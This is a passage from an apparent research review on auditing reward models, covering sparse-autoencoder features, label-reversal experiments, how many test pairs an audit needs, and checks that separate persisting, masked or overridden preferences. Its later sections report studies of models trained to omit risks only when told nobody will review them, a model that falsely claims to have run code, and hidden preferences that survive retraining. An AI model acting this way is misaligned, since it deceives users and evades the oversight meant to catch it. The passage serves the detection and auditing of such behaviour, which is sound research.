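Preference training may also leave different traces from training a language model on documents. A document about cakes pushes the language model towards cake, but in a medical preference pair both responses are about medicine. Leaning towards medicine would raise both scores and leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. If the overfitting explanation is right, a reward model's trace should reflect what separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones and little of their shared subject. Such a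 trace would be more useful to an auditor, but nobody has tested this prediction. A generative reward model still has a vocabulary output, so Diff Mining could run on it unchanged.

### Features inside a reward model

Sparse autoencoders don't need the earlier model. They approximate an internal state as a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active, f. At the final layer, multiplying by the scalar head splits the score in the same way, apart from a constant:

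r ≈ f₁ (w · d₁) + f₂ (w · d₂) + …

Each w · d is the number of points that a feature adds to the score per unit of activity.

In an early forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs studied a reward model with about seven billion weights, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and found mostly superficial features. Features for "I don't know" and for web addresses lowered the score, and one for "No problem!" after "Thank you" raised it. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The features explained only part of the differences in score. A reader later found 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred response did, which probably explains why web addresses lowered the score.

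The nearest thing to an audit of a specialised reward model is by Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*. They trained Llama reward models with one and three billion weights on about 102,000 pairs about safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's states. They ranked each feature by

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is its total activity on chosen responses, h⁻ its total on rejected ones, and C a constant that prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o gave 32 of the high-ranking features the top rating for relevance to safety.

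To test whether these features mattered, the researchers used them to select training pairs, reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench. Without reversed labels, it scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

| How they selected the pairs | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Chat, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
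|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By reward margin | 89.9 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

About 500 reversed pairs, chosen by their features, lowered safety accuracy by nine points and left chat accuracy unchanged. This is good evidence that the features track something the reward model uses to judge safety. The verbal labels are less reliable. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its s of 0.59 means it is more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to refusals that name the harm. An auditor who read only the label could get the direction of the preference wrong.

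Reusing an autoencoder trained on the base language model saves work, but the ones that Sun and colleagues reused failed in the later layers, where an auditor most needs them. When Nadaf projected the states at each layer of an older Skywork reward model onto the scalar head, the margin reached half its final size, on average, only about 90% of the way through the network. An autoencoder for those late layers has to be trained on the reward model itself.

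A large contribution to the score doesn't show that a component caused it. On one test pair, the last feed-forward layer contributed 5.6 points to the margin, but replacing its output with the output for the other response had almost no effect. Replacing the first layer's output changed the score by 30 points. Nadaf made this comparison on only one pair per category, but in both models tested, a component's contribution was a poor guide to the effect of replacing its output.

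None of these studies compared a reward model's features before and after a small fine-tune. Such a comparison should include the activities f on the same responses as well as w · d. Puri and Prakash's fine-tunes barely changed the direction of the scalar head, so with a fixed set of features, w · d would have been almost the same after the reversal. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains its autoencoder on the difference between the chosen and rejected states, which would suit this comparison because any shift common to both responses cancels. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that every score comes from a few identifiable features.

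### How many test pairs an audit needs

The bias tests supplied with Nadaf's library use one to three pairs each, and one of them returned an infinite effect size. Nadaf advises users to supply larger sets. The number of pairs needed depends on how rare an error the auditor wants to rule out.

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs correctly. If its true error rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

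p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test on 100 pairs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.95%, at 95% confidence.

| Pairs ranked without an error | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 799 | 0.37% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The two original reward models in Puri and Prakash's main test made no errors on 799 pairs, about 100 in each of eight domains. The 0.37% upper limit on the error rate applies only to an equal mixture of those domains. A 3% error rate in legal advice and zero elsewhere would give the same average, so each domain needs its own limit, which is 3% with 100 pairs. For all eight limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about 4.9%.

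Averages across domains can also hide errors. The politeness control made errors on 9.5% of pairs overall, but on 22% of medical pairs and only 2% of relationship pairs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports similar unevenness among general reward models. When researchers altered the test material, performance held up in mathematics and code but often got worse in chat and safety. One model was exceptionally steady on code but weak on safety, so a low error rate in one domain is poor evidence of a low error rate in another.

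The formula assumes that the test pairs are a random sample of the cases the reward model will score. A hundred pairs that one language model wrote from one set of instructions may repeat a few situations, and so provide less information than a hundred independent pairs. They are also weak evidence about other kinds of question. The reversal was much weaker on open-ended questions, for example, so an audit should vary the format as well as the subject.

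Margins can reveal a change with far fewer pairs than error counts can. The politeness control's average margin for sound advice fell by 34 points, and the standard deviation of the original margins was 13.3. With 20 pairs, the standard error of that fall would be about 3 points, so the change would be unmistakable. The same 20 pairs would contain about two errors on average, and none 14% of the time.

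### Which checks separate the three outcomes

An audit can score the same set of pairs several times to test whether a preference persists, is masked or has been overridden. The table gives the expected result of each check, assuming the fine-tuned model can still tell good answers from bad in general.

| Check | Persisting | Masked | Overridden | Tried on reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings in many domains, compared with the earlier model | Same order | Lost or reversed | Lost or reversed | Yes |
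| Average margin divided by its spread, compared with the earlier model | Clearly positive | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative | Yes |
| The same measurements after a little unrelated training | Still positive | Returns | Does not return | No |
| Speed of relearning, compared with a control model | Little to relearn | Faster | No faster | No |

Puri and Prakash did the first two checks, and their politeness control makes the second more informative. On RewardBench 2, every fine-tune of the Llama model shrank the spread of scores by a factor of three to six in each category, which accuracy doesn't measure. In most categories, the harmful fine-tunes shrank the spread about as much as the control did, but in safety they shrank it 1.36 and 1.51 times as much. An auditor who compared the spreads with a control's would therefore have had a reason to look at safety, without writing any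 new test pairs.

The first check could also use other tests of reward models' values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how well reward models' scores on controversial topics match the opinions of different demographic groups. The match was poor for several groups, and prompting the models to take a group's view did not fix it. Running this test before and after a fine-tune would show whether the model had moved towards some groups' opinions and away from others'.

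Only the last two checks can distinguish a masked preference from an overridden one. The evidence that they might work comes from language models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model learns a behaviour when training can change only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights. They made five Qwen models that misbehaved (for example, by leaving out clear risks) only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks drew out the bad behaviour from these models no more often than from control models that never misbehaved.

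The researchers then trained each model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, without the prompt that triggered it. When training could change 5% of the weights, the models with the hidden behaviour learned it more strongly than the controls in all five cases. The controls caught up when too many weights could change, and neither model learned anything when too few could. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, the model reached 64% of the score that full training produced for this behaviour, and 0% for two others that it was not known to have.

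A relearning test on a reversed reward model could restrict training to a small share of the weights in the same way. However, the behaviours that Kane and colleagues uncovered were still active in some contexts. A masked preference may no longer appear in any context, so the method might be less sensitive to it. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

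Unrelated training may fail to bring back a preference that the model still holds. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a language model that went through further reinforcement learning on mathematics after researchers had given it a hidden preference. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, but auditors still recovered the hidden preference in 28 of 30 attempts. If a preference added to a reward model lasted as well, it would keep masking the older one. An auditor should therefore repeat the measurement after several amounts and kinds of unrelated training before concluding that the fine-tune overrode the old preference.

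Repeating tests also produces false alarms. In the open-ended audits in *Distill to Detect*, about a quarter of the sessions reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had trained into the models. The paper therefore counts how many independent sessions recovered the same preference, rather than treating a single positive result as a detection. If an audit runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An apparent return of an old preference should therefore be confirmed with a second set of pairs.
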